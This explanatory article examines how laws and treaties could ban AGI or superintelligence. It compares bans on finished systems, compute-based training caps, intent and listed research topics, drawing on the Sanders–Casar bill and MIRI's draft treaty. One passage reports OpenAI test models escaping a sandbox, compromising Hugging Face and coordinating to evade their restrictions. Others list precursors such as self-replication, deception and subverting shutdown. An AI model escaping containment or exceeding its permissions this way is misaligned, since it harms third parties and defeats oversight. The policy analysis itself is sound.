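# Which research fields a prohibition on AGI development must cover

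## What a ban on AGI development can forbid

A ban on AGI development is a proposed law or treaty that would stop people from building artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that performs at about human level across most cognitive tasks. Most of its advocates worry less about AGI than about the superintelligence that could follow it. Superintelligence, also called artificial superintelligence (ASI), is a system substantially more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Advocates fear that such a system would act on goals its makers never chose and that humans could not regain control. The proposals differ in scope. A ban can cover only the finished system, or it can also cover the research that makes such systems cheaper and more capable, much of which also serves medicine, engineering and everyday software.

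### Computing power, algorithms and data

Engineers build a modern AI system by setting up a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. An automated process called training then tunes the weights using a huge stock of examples. The system's capability depends on the computing power used in training, the data, and the algorithms, which include both the program's design and the procedure by which it learns.

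The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer. A thousand chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about twelve days of continuous running to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the training of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about four times that figure. The paper is a draft treaty with commentary, written by four people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against the early creation of superintelligence.

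A training threshold is a number of FLOP above which the law forbids a training run or requires approval for it. The MIRI draft would forbid runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². American legislators have proposed higher thresholds. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Its pause on advanced AI starts at 10²⁵ FLOP, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. An older Senate bill on testing advanced AI, S. 2938, starts at 10²⁶, according to a summary by CongressDocket, a website that tracks legislation.

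Regulators like computing thresholds because chips are easy to find and count. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft points out that Nvidia designs most AI chips and TSMC makes them, using machines that only ASML builds. But algorithmic progress comes from ideas, which don't depend on a few suppliers. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that gives the same capability for less computing, or more capability for the same computing.

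Suppose training a model to a certain level of skill takes 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP today, eight times the MIRI limit. Scher and colleagues put the historical rate of algorithmic progress at a factor of three a year. At that rate, reaching the same skill would take about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP after one year and 0.9 × 10²⁴ after two, which puts the training run below the limit without better chips or cheating. Algorithmic progress at the same rate would offset the hundredfold difference between a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP and one of 10²⁶ in a little over four years.

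### The stages at which a ban can act

Suppose a mathematician at a university, with bridge design in mind, proves a theorem about how quickly a certain kind of search procedure settles on a good answer. Two engineers at a company called Tern read her paper and work out a training method that needs a third of the usual computing. They test it on forty small models of 10²¹ FLOP each, and it works. Tern then trains a large model with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 6 × 10²⁴. The model can do most of what Tern's own researchers do, including inventing better training methods, and Tern sells access to it.

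An AGI project moves from basic knowledge to AI methods, experiments, a large training run, a finished system, and finally deployment. A ban can apply at any of these stages, and the differences between the options are easiest to see by starting with deployment and working backward.

If the law forbids only deployment, Tern may still build the model and use it in-house to work on a successor, though it cannot sell access. A ban on the finished system closes that gap, at least on paper. But Scher and colleagues stress that the field has no reliable way to predict when a system will develop dangerous capabilities, so Tern might well learn that it had broken the law only by testing a model it had already built.

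A ban on large training runs applies before the model exists, and it limits something an inspector can measure. Tern's run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP exceeds the MIRI limit, so it does not take place. But the engineers still know their method, and so does everyone who has heard of it. Another improvement of the same size would reduce the run to about 0.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP alone would no longer stop it.

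To prevent that, the law would have to cover the forty experiments or the method itself, and counting chips would detect neither. Each small run is a tenth of the size at which even the MIRI draft begins to require approval, and from outside it may look like a student project. An agency would need to know what the engineers were trying to find out. Scher and colleagues rely on whistleblowers, intelligence work and interviews with researchers for this part of their treaty, all of which are slower and more intrusive than a register of chips.

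The mathematician's theorem is dual-use, meaning that it serves both harmless purposes and the one a ban is meant to stop. A ban on basic knowledge would have to forbid her to prove or publish it, and someone would have to predict that a result about bridges would make AI cheaper. The MIRI draft limits training and restricts certain AI methods and chip research, but it does not restrict basic knowledge such as her theorem or narrow applications such as medical diagnosis.

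### AGI and superintelligence as legal terms

A ban on AGI or superintelligence needs a definition that a court can apply, and neither term has an agreed one. "Human level" could refer to an average adult, a competent professional or the best specialist alive, and "most cognitive tasks" does not specify who decides which tasks count. Real systems also have uneven abilities, so a model that outdid every living mathematician but could not plan a week of its own work would count as superhuman on one list of tasks and fall well short on another.

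Whether the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act covers AGI can depend on the verb in its definition of superintelligence. In their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, which includes AGI. Their press release of 23 September, published in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, uses only "exceeds" and refers to most domains. Under the later wording, a system that only matches human performance is not superintelligence unless it could also destroy or disempower humanity. Summaries of S. 2938 differ in a similar way. CongressDocket gives "superhuman cognitive performance" as part of that bill's definition, while LegisLetter's *S. 2938* refers to systems that match or exceed human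 cognition.

AGI may already exist. Sanders first announced his bill on 3 September, the day OpenAI released its model Astra. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If a law had banned AGI by name, prosecutors might have used his remark as evidence, and a court would have had no agreed test to check it against.

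The word "superintelligence" now has a second official meaning. On 29 September President Trump signed an executive order that tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that, for now, the new term covers exactly what the old one covered in federal law. That includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that humans set, such as a spam filter. The order doesn't change any statute, but it asks for a proposed legal definition by late November. If Congress adopted a broad definition, a ban would have to include its own definition of superintelligence or use another word.

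Most current proposals still name superintelligence rather than AGI. The plainest reason comes from Scher and colleagues, who regard a misaligned superintelligence (one whose goals conflict with human interests) as the threat that nobody can undo. A narrower target is also easier to defend politically. According to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar stressed that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he praised medical breakthroughs.

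A ban that waited for superintelligence would probably come too late, however. AI research is cognitive work, so a company with a system that did it at human level could run many copies to improve the next version, then hand the job to that version. Scher and colleagues think this loop might produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. The copies would also find more efficient algorithms, which would offset any limit on chips, and inspectors would then have to police the everyday running of models as well as their training. So the MIRI draft, despite its title, aims to halt progress before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research. Casar similarly says his bill would halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". To work, a ban on superintelligence must also cover at least AGI that could automate AI research.

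### Enforcement, and the debate in late 2026

A single state could enforce a ban within its borders, and the Sanders–Casar bill would create a federal department to do so, but other countries could continue development. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that a pact between the two countries without global enforcement would hold for perhaps a couple of years. They therefore want a treaty body, led at first by the United States and China. A more speculative option is a guardian AI, a deliberately limited superintelligence tasked with preventing catastrophes, including rival superintelligence projects. It would have to be built before it could enforce anything, and building it would conflict with a ban on superintelligence.

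Within about a year, calls for a ban have moved from open letters to draft laws. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support. In September 2026, Miotti urged governments to act without "waiting for another warning shot" (*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, 2026). The Sanders–Casar bill went to committee in both chambers that month, and the Associated Press gave it long odds (*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Los Angeles Times). After Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original backers, asked her party to put a pause and a ban at the top of its agenda (Landes, *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*).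 The bill lapses when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Trump, who opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, could veto it (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, VOA).

Governments have agreed on much less among themselves. VOA also reported that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed in November that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI, though no written statement from the talks mentioned it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states at a summit in Barbados to begin discussing a framework for managing AI risks, rather than a prohibition, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. More than 30 political leaders have backed creating an international AI agency, and the next chance to press for one is a summit in Geneva in June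 2027, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026).

### Three views on research

Some supporters of a ban would not restrict any research field. They think the law should forbid the systems themselves, the training runs that produce them, or the intent to build them, and that scientists should be able to study and publish as before.

Others would add a short list of forbidden topics, such as training methods that sharply cut the computing power a general-purpose system needs, because progress on those topics would undo the limits on training. Scher and colleagues take this view. They accept that the restrictions may be somewhat broad within AI, but hope the damage to other fields will be negligible.

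Sceptics reply that nobody can draw up such a list, because AGI research uses the same optimization, statistics and software as the rest of computer science. If they are right, a government would have to choose between a ban that misses important research and one that also restricts people like the mathematician with her bridges.

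## Banning systems, training runs or intent, and leaving research fields free

The simplest way to protect the mathematician and her theorem is to write a ban that names no research field. She could publish her result, and anyone could teach it or improve on it. The law would apply only to people who built a forbidden system, carried out a forbidden training run, or set out to do either.

The legal case for such a ban begins with fair notice. American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids. A law against "research that contributes to AGI" would invite that challenge, because a statistician can't know which of her results someone will later use to train a model. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP is much easier to recognise. The thousand chips in the earlier example would have to run continuously for nearly four months to reach that total, so nobody would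 do it by accident, and a prosecutor could show a jury the chip orders, electricity bills and training logs.

Enforcement would also be less intrusive, because inspectors could concentrate on companies with thousands of advanced chips and leave university departments alone. They would be more likely to keep the goodwill of AI researchers, whose tips and advice any ban needs. Some researchers already support a ban. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who spoke only for himself, called a ban on developing superintelligence "a positive change for the foreseeable future", according to the Los Angeles Times. People in his position would probably find it harder to back a law that criminalised their own specialities.

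The companies' own safety promises took a similar form. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quoted earlier commitments by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to halt or delay models that became too capable for their safeguards. Those commitments covered particular models and what they could do, and a ban on systems would make something similar law.

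### Banning the finished system

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. It had no number when its sponsors presented it on 23 September, but Landes later identified the Senate version as S. 5493 and the House version as H.R. 10538. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports a definition from the bill's text that closely follows the sponsors' press release of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted.

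That definition is narrower than the one in the one-page summary that Sanders and Casar issued when they announced the bill.

| | Summary for the 3 September announcement | Release of 23 September |
|---|---|---|
| Level of ability | matches or exceeds humans | exceeds humans |
| Breadth | a broad range of domains or tasks | most domains |
| Abilities not yet on display | includes systems that someone could easily modify to reach that level | not mentioned |
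| Threat to humanity | could plan and carry out its disempowerment, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government | could destroy or disempower it, including by overthrowing the federal government |

The change from "match or exceed" to "exceeds" matters most for a company like Tern. Suppose its model does every desk job as well as a good employee but no better, and so falls outside the later test of human performance. Tern could still run ten thousand copies day and night to design the model's successor. Each copy would only match a human researcher, but together they might achieve far more than any human team. A court would have to decide whether the test applies to one copy or to the whole group.

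The change in breadth permits a different kind of system. A model that outperformed every human at mathematics, programming and molecular biology, but was mediocre at law, teaching, management and many other kinds of work, might count as superhuman across "a broad range" of domains. It would not exceed humans in "most" domains. But programming and mathematics are the domains that matter most to someone worried about automated AI research.

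The missing phrase about modification could matter just as much. Developers often add abilities to a model after the main training run, by giving it tools or training it a little more. If the enacted text didn't cover those abilities, a company could keep a model just below the legal threshold and have the final adjustment ready to make.

Under the bill, individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes this as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence anyone had built.

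According to Stan, the bill's pause on systems trained with 10²⁵ FLOP or more would start at once and last until the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Roll Call adds that companies would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. Because the pause depends partly on staffing, a president could hasten its end by filling the department quickly or extend it by leaving posts empty.

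None of the sponsors' summaries describes a ban on a field of research. The bill comes closest in restricting AI that develops AI. Casar told reporters that it targets "recursive self-improvement", which Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* describes as AI models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input. This restriction applies to what a machine can do, so an engineer would commit no offence by inventing a better training method, though a model's inventing the same method unaided might be evidence of a forbidden ability.

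The Act could still restrict research, because its penalties cover anyone who attempts to violate "or circumvent" the pause. Suppose Tern's engineers find a method that brings a planned training run from twice the trigger to just below it. If a court treated the invention as circumvention, the Act would punish efficiency research without naming it, and engineers would have to guess which improvements were safe to make. If the court did not, any company could escape the pause by training more efficiently. A clear statute would have to state whether such improvements count as circumvention.

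Britain also has a bill. In early September, Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that bills in both countries sought to ban superintelligent AI. Both bills therefore target the same kind of system, though the countries could still define it differently, and either could add a pause on training.

### The objection that a ban on the result comes too late

In *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome* (2025), the lawyer Katalina Hernandez objected to the many proposals that in effect define the forbidden system as one that could cause human extinction. She argued that regulation has to apply before the harm, and that a regulator cannot use such a definition in time. If a system can be shown to meet the definition only after it has disempowered humanity, nobody will be able to enforce the ban.

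The objection is weaker against a definition based on human performance, which testers can check without waiting for a disaster. But they need a model to test, and by the time one exists, the danger may have begun. In July 2026, OpenAI models still being tested broke out of an isolated environment and compromised another company, Hugging Face. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders said that more than 1,000 AI agents took part in coordinated efforts to get around their restrictions, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. Those models were not superintelligent by any definition in the bill, but the episode gives reason to doubt that a developer will notice a forbidden ability promptly and stop.

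Hernandez proposed banning measurable precursors, meaning abilities or conditions that come before the harm. Arms control offers a model, because inspectors can weigh plutonium without deciding whether it would have led to deaths. For AI, she suggested precursors such as a system's ability to copy itself to other machines without help, acquire resources on a large scale, or deceive systematically. She also favoured strict liability, under which a prosecutor need not prove what the developer intended.

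The Sanders–Casar bill already contains something like this. Roll Call reported that it would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Other descriptions are milder. Stan reported that the bill's section-by-section summary treats self-modification as a warning sign. The sponsors' first press release listed systems that can subvert shutdown commands among those to ban, but in their one-page summary, the new agency would instead supervise the removal of that ability. The difference matters a great deal to a developer who finds such an ability halfway through a project, because it could mean 20 years in prison rather than a duty to report and repair it.

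The precursors, as news reports describe them, are also too vague for a criminal court. A poker program deceives humans whenever it bluffs. A spam filter that learns from its mistakes modifies, in a sense, its own functions. A chemistry search engine gives a weapon designer some help, as does a textbook. A usable law would need a test and a threshold for each ability. The test for self-improvement might measure how many AI engineering problems a model solves without human help. The test for weapons might compare what novices could plan using the model with what they could plan using an ordinary search engine.

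Someone would have to develop those tests and keep them up to date. S. 2938, the older U.S. Senate bill on testing, would set up a federal programme to gather such evidence, with the stated purpose of giving Congress empirical data for oversight. Good tests would make a ban on precursors easier to enforce, but a model may fail a test only because the testers didn't prompt it in the right way, and no one can test a model until it at least partly exists. Regulators could reduce the delay by testing unfinished models at intervals during training, which would fit the sponsors' plan to monitor frontier systems at all stages of their lifecycle. To act before training starts, they would need to measure something other than the model's abilities.

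### Banning large training runs

The amount of computing is the obvious candidate, because a company has to arrange for it in advance. A 2023 open letter calling for an international AI treaty proposed global compute thresholds as one of the treaty's main components. Countries would jointly uphold a limit on the computing used to train any one model, and lower it over time as algorithms improve. The letter also proposed a shared international laboratory for AI safety and a commission to monitor compliance.

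The drafters expected research to weaken the cap and chose to lower the cap instead of restricting the research. If a new method gave the same capability for a third of the computing, the treaty body would cut the limit to a third, and the method's inventor could publish freely. For supporters of free research, this is the most direct answer to algorithmic progress. It works only if the body learns of the improvement soon enough and its members agree to act. A company that kept its method secret could keep training under the old limit. Each cut would also bring smaller projects under the law, so a limit written for a few giant companies might eventually apply to university laboratories.

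Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, has proposed capping the computation used to run models as well as to train them. His essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) suggests hard limits of 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ FLOP a second for operating a system. The training limit is a hundred times the trigger in the Sanders–Casar bill and a thousand times the limit in the MIRI draft. The operating limit would allow about 100,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, to work together on one system.

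The operating limit addresses a weakness in any cap on training alone. A company can get more out of a finished model by letting it work longer on each problem or by running many copies side by side, and neither adds to the training total. Tern's ten thousand copies would all come from one lawful training run. The operating limit could stop such a project from growing indefinitely if inspectors treated the copies as one system instead of letting Tern register each one separately.

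Aguirre combines the caps with legal liability, which he would make heaviest for systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. He thinks this combination makes AGI dangerous. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins may be far better at its task than any biologist, but it is neither general nor autonomous, so its developer would face less liability. Companies would then have a financial reason to build narrow tools, and lawmakers would not have to tell scientists which ideas to avoid. The scheme's weakness is that liability deters only people who expect to be around to pay. The losses Aguirre worries about would also exceed any company's assets, which is one reason he doesn't rely on lawsuits alone.

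A cruder method is to limit the supply of computing for everyone. Sanders introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in March, six months before his bill on superintelligence. It would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. Inspectors could easily detect construction, and the bill would not restrict what researchers may study. But the moratorium is less well targeted at AGI than a cap on individual training runs, because it would delay a hospital's new data centre along with an AI company's, and would still let a developer with enough chips already installed carry on with its largest run.

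Caps on training runs fit well with the case for leaving research fields free. The offence is measurable and occurs before the dangerous system exists. Because large runs take months of deliberate work, the law can also apply strict liability without punishing innocent people. The main weakness of any cap is algorithmic progress, which lets smaller runs produce equally capable systems.

### Banning the purpose

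A law aimed at intent would not depend on a compute threshold measured in FLOP. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a researcher who writes as TsviBT, raised the possibility in a 2024 question on the forum LessWrong, *What could a policy banning AGI look like?* He asked how a government could ban attempts to create AGI, as distinct from slowing AI down in general. Possible offences included writing an AGI, paying someone to do so, and conspiring to do so. He noted that such a law would have to define what it means to try, and compared this problem to the one posed by existing crimes that depend on a person's state of mind.

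Many crimes depend on intent. Under the traditional definition of burglary, entering a building becomes burglary if the intruder means to commit another crime inside. Carrying a drug becomes a more serious offence if the carrier means to sell it. Juries infer intent from messages, purchases, preparations and the testimony of colleagues. A statute against attempting to build AGI could work in the same way, and ordinarily it would also require some concrete step toward the goal, so that nobody could be convicted for intent alone.

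This would fully protect the mathematician, since she was thinking about bridges. It would also cover Tern's forty small experiments, which no computing threshold could cover without also covering student projects. A training method that needs less compute would not weaken it, because attempting to build AGI would be the same offence at 10²¹ FLOP as at 10²⁵.

Benson-Tilsen argued that a ban of this kind could slow research even if people could evade it. Researchers generally want to publish their work and feel that society approves of it. A large project also has to tell investors and recruits what it is for. If its leaders replaced the word "AGI" with a euphemism, hundreds of employees would still need to understand the real goal, and any of them could report it.

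A ban based on intent is hard to apply to people who sincerely describe their goal in other terms. Imagine researchers at a firm called Larch who say they are building a scientific tool for battery chemists. It will read the literature, suggest experiments, write its own software to analyse the results, and learn from each round. The researchers and their investors want better batteries. But little in the design is specific to batteries, so if the tool works, a geneticist could soon use it too, as could an AI company looking for better training methods.

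Whether Larch has broken the law depends on the state of mind that the statute requires. The Model Penal Code, an influential American template for criminal law, distinguishes several. Under its strictest standard, purpose, a prosecutor must show that the team consciously aimed to create AGI. The nine would be acquitted even if their tool turned out to be an AGI. Under the knowledge standard, the prosecutor must show that they were practically certain their work would produce one. Experts disagree about which methods lead to AGI, so few defendants could be certain, and Larch would probably be acquitted again.

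A standard of recklessness would make conviction more likely. The prosecutor would need to show that the team consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk of creating AGI. Someone at Larch has surely noticed how general the tool is. But many people who work on ordinary language software, robotics or automated programming have noticed the same about their own tools, and they would have to wonder whether they could be prosecuted too. University lawyers, who have no way to judge the risk, might advise them to drop any project that looked too general. Some fields would become legally risky to work in, even though the statute named none of them.

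A more careful statute could be based on developers' conduct instead of their professed aims. Larch's claim to be working on batteries would be credible if it trained its tool only on chemistry, tested it only on batteries and removed abilities that the chemists didn't need. If it rewarded staff for raising scores in law, medicine and AI engineering, a jury could reasonably doubt that claim. Such rules would give honest teams a way to protect themselves, but they would also lead courts back to measuring what the system can do, which a ban on purpose was meant to avoid.

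A ban based on intent would not cover a company that built AGI by accident. A company might enlarge a customer-service model only to answer more complaints, then find that the model could do AI research. This is a serious gap because developers cannot reliably predict which abilities will appear. Strict liability for large training runs would cover it, as Hernandez's argument implies, because the company would be guilty of exceeding the limit whatever its aim. The two kinds of ban therefore work better together, since a cap would cover large runs regardless of motive and a law against attempts would cover smaller projects whose members plainly intend to build AGI.

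Even that combination does not cover one kind of researcher. Suppose an engineer openly wants to make general-purpose models cheaper to train. She tests her ideas on small models and publishes the one that works, with no plan to build an AGI or to help anyone in particular build one. She has not created a forbidden system, exceeded a limit or formed a forbidden intent, but her paper has made the cap easier to evade for everyone who reads it.

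## Forbidding a short list of AI research topics

Article VIII of MIRI's draft agreement, the most developed proposal for restricting AI research by topic, targets results like hers. Scher and colleagues of MIRI's Technical Governance Team published the draft in November 2025. Under their plan, the engineer could still study and teach machine learning and apply it to medicine or engineering. But it could be illegal to develop, publish or teach a method that made general-purpose models much cheaper to train.

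### The case for restricting research

The four authors call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea" and write that the prospect does not excite them. They argue only that a halt cannot work while algorithms keep improving, and they offer this mainly as a description of the problem, not as a value judgement. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is dangerous could accept that claim and still oppose the ban.

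They expect unrestricted research to undermine limits on training in three ways. Steady progress would force inspectors to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips, until ordinary home computers became dangerous. They doubt anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try. A sudden large discovery could weaken the limits with little warning. And an AI paradigm other than deep learning, the approach behind today's systems, might need so little computing that limiting it would hardly matter. The problem with monitoring home computers also counts against relying on the 2023 open letter's proposal, a cap that falls as methods improve.

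Inspectors could not find most of this research by looking for chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the methods behind the large language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, to work out about half of those methods. Scher knows of no technique that could reliably find every group of chips that small. A research ban would therefore depend heavily on people's willingness to obey it.

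Supporters think most people would obey a ban on AI research. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would cause human extinction. *Why a research ban?*, on the book's website, describes research into more powerful and efficient algorithms as "a lethal poison for humanity". It acknowledges that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private, but offers a guess that a ban on publishing new ones would deter perhaps 99.9 percent of people and nearly all corporations. Scher, who is more cautious, expects total effort on frontier AI research to fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, and calls the figure speculative. Neither estimate is based on data, and the remaining effort might come largely from secret government projects, which have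 the most money and the least fear of prosecution.

### The restricted topics

Article VIII restricts "only research that would materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification of compliance". It introduces its four categories with the word "includes", so an agency could treat them as examples rather than a complete list.

One category covers improvements to methods for training general-purpose AI systems. An improvement qualifies if it would "significantly" increase a model's capabilities toward superintelligent performance, or "dramatically" reduce the computing needed to develop such a system. It might be a new network design, a better rule for adjusting the weights, or a way of choosing training examples that lets a model learn as much from half the text. Tern's method, which needs a third of the usual computing, is a clear candidate.

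The draft does not define "general-purpose". A chatbot that answers questions on any subject surely qualifies. A model that translates between a hundred languages is harder to classify, because it performs only one task but has to handle text about everything. A model that writes software is also harder to classify, since software can do almost anything.

Another category is decentralized training. Developers normally train a large model in one place, because the chips must constantly exchange updates over very fast connections. A decentralized method lets chips at many sites train one model over slower links. The draft would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to sit in a monitored facility. By the authors' estimate, 16 H100s would take two years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. A hundred such groups would take about a week, if linking them caused no loss of efficiency.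 The law would still count them as a single cluster, but inspectors would have to find a hundred small sites instead of one large one. Article VIII therefore restricts decentralized methods that would enable the development of superintelligence outside monitored facilities, along with any training method specifically optimized to evade the FLOP limits.

The other two categories cover better ways to manufacture AI chips and faster or more efficient chip designs, which would make a secret data centre easier to supply and hide.

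### The exemption for specific applications

Application-specific research, meaning AI work aimed at one task, remains allowed if it does not advance general cognitive capabilities toward superintelligence. Article VIII encourages it and gives as examples medical diagnostics, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robotics for specific tasks.

Research with a useful purpose can still lose the exemption if it advances general capabilities. Larch, the firm that wants better batteries, works in materials science, which is on the encouraged list. But little in its tool is specific to batteries, so its work may advance general capabilities too. An agency can examine what Larch has made without deciding what its founders hoped for, which avoids some of the trouble with a ban on intent. Without this limit, a company could claim the exemption for a system that discovers better training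 methods, because the article names scientific discovery as a specific application and AI research is a science.

The wording is less precise about small gains in general capabilities. One paragraph leaves application research unrestricted if it does not advance general capabilities "toward ASI levels". The next permits and encourages such research only if it does not advance general capabilities, without that qualifier. Suppose a speech therapist adapts a language model for stroke patients and finds that it also follows long conversations slightly better. Her work is unrestricted under the first paragraph because it comes nowhere near superintelligence, but it does not meet the condition in the second. It is probably allowed, though her university might want written confirmation.

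The limits on training still apply to exempt research. A medical model that needs more than 10²² FLOP requires approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and its developers may use only techniques on the draft's AI Technique Whitelist. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for medicine, self-driving cars and safety evaluations, including runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Below 10²² FLOP, researchers may use techniques not on the list unless Article VIII prohibits them.

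### Controlled and prohibited research

A treaty office called the Research Controls division would sort restricted research into two tiers, controlled and prohibited. Researchers could continue controlled research, but their government would have to monitor it and make it available to the division for review. Article VIII contains no test for deciding which tier a project belongs in. Scher's 2026 paper still leaves open where the boundary should lie and concentrates on how governments could check compliance once they had drawn one.

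In the controlled tier his paper describes, researchers might have to register their plans in advance and submit papers for review before publication. AI programs could screen their code, full-time auditors could work in their offices, and inspectors might oversee monitoring software on their work computers. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could keep offering their existing models to customers, but could no longer do research to improve frontier capabilities.

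Article VIII also forbids governments to assist, encourage or share prohibited research. The forbidden acts include funding, procuring, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing, providing controlled tools or chips, and facilitating collaboration. Scher and colleagues made the list long to prevent evasion across borders. They give the example of a company in one country that employs someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. The list requires each of the three governments to stop the part that happens in its own country.

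These duties bind governments, which would apply them to individuals through national law. Each country would have to prevent prohibited research by anyone in its jurisdiction and set penalties strong enough to deter it. Scher thinks these could include prison. In a footnote to the draft, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. The draft would also require every country to have a secure system for reporting and containing accidental discoveries, such as a student stumbling on a prohibited method.

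The bans on teaching and publishing could affect people who never run an experiment, such as a thesis supervisor or a journal editor. They apply only to prohibited research, so a lecturer could still teach controlled topics. The article contains no explicit rule for methods published before the treaty. Its main category concerns "improvements", so textbooks probably remain legal, but a final version should make that clear.

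In the United States, these bans would also face a constitutional challenge. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that government classification of AI research would be "a classic prior restraint". American courts are especially hostile to such restraints, which stop speech before it happens. Scher is also the lead author of the draft agreement, so the objection is hard to dismiss as an opponent's. Scher and the draft's coauthors suggest that governments could begin with restrictions on publication and funding. Funding restrictions look much easier in the United States, since an agency can decline to pay for a project without forbidding anyone to discuss it.

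### The earlier draft

The website for *If Anyone Builds It* has an earlier version of the treaty with a much wider research ban. Article VIII of that version has the same two tiers, though it calls the forbidden tier "banned", and almost the same list of forbidden acts. It differs mainly in which research the restrictions cover.

| | Earlier draft | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | any improvement in frontier methods that raises capability or efficiency | improvements that significantly raise capability toward superintelligence or dramatically cut computing |
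| Decentralized training | all such methods, and any method optimized for consumer hardware | methods that would enable superintelligence outside monitored sites, or that are specifically optimized to evade the limits |
| AI paradigms other than machine learning | all research | research that would materially advance toward superintelligence |
| Application-specific research | no exemption | free if it does not advance general capabilities |

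In the earlier version, efficiency covers "deployment, or use" as well as development. An engineer who found a way to build frontier models that ran on half the electricity would have been doing restricted research, even if the models were no more capable and no cheaper to train. A teacher who devised a method for training small models on school laptops would also have been doing restricted research, because laptops are consumer hardware. The November draft probably wouldn't restrict either person's work.

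The old wording also covered every approach to AI outside machine learning, including programs that follow hand-written logical rules, a decades-old technique that runs on any office computer. The authors now want only the option to restrict such approaches if they seem likely to lead to superintelligence. They name symbolic reasoning, fast genetic algorithms and brain-inspired AI as possibilities.

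The definitions made the earlier ban even wider. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* defines the methods used to create frontier models as the broad set of methods used in AI development, including network designs, data curation and training algorithms. The definition excludes techniques that do not change a model's weights, such as prompting (wording a request to get a better answer). The November draft keeps this definition, but its Article VIII no longer uses the defined phrase. The earlier draft also provided for monitoring the "whereabouts" of researchers who had worked on restricted topics or were working on adjacent ones, while the November draft mentions only their employment.

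In his August 2025 talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) summarised the earlier plan's research article as "basically saying you're not allowed to do AI research". He called the idea "only a little crazy", since governments already forbid some dangerous research in other fields, and named verifying the ban as one of the plan's weak points.

### How narrow the November draft is

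The difference between the two drafts depends largely on the words "materially", "significantly" and "dramatically", none of which is defined by a number. The paper gives one example of a major innovation, citing an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. If "dramatically" means something on that scale, Tern's threefold saving is legal. If it means a factor of two, Tern's method is restricted. If a saving of a few percent is enough, almost every efficiency gain is restricted and the draft is nearly as broad as its predecessor.

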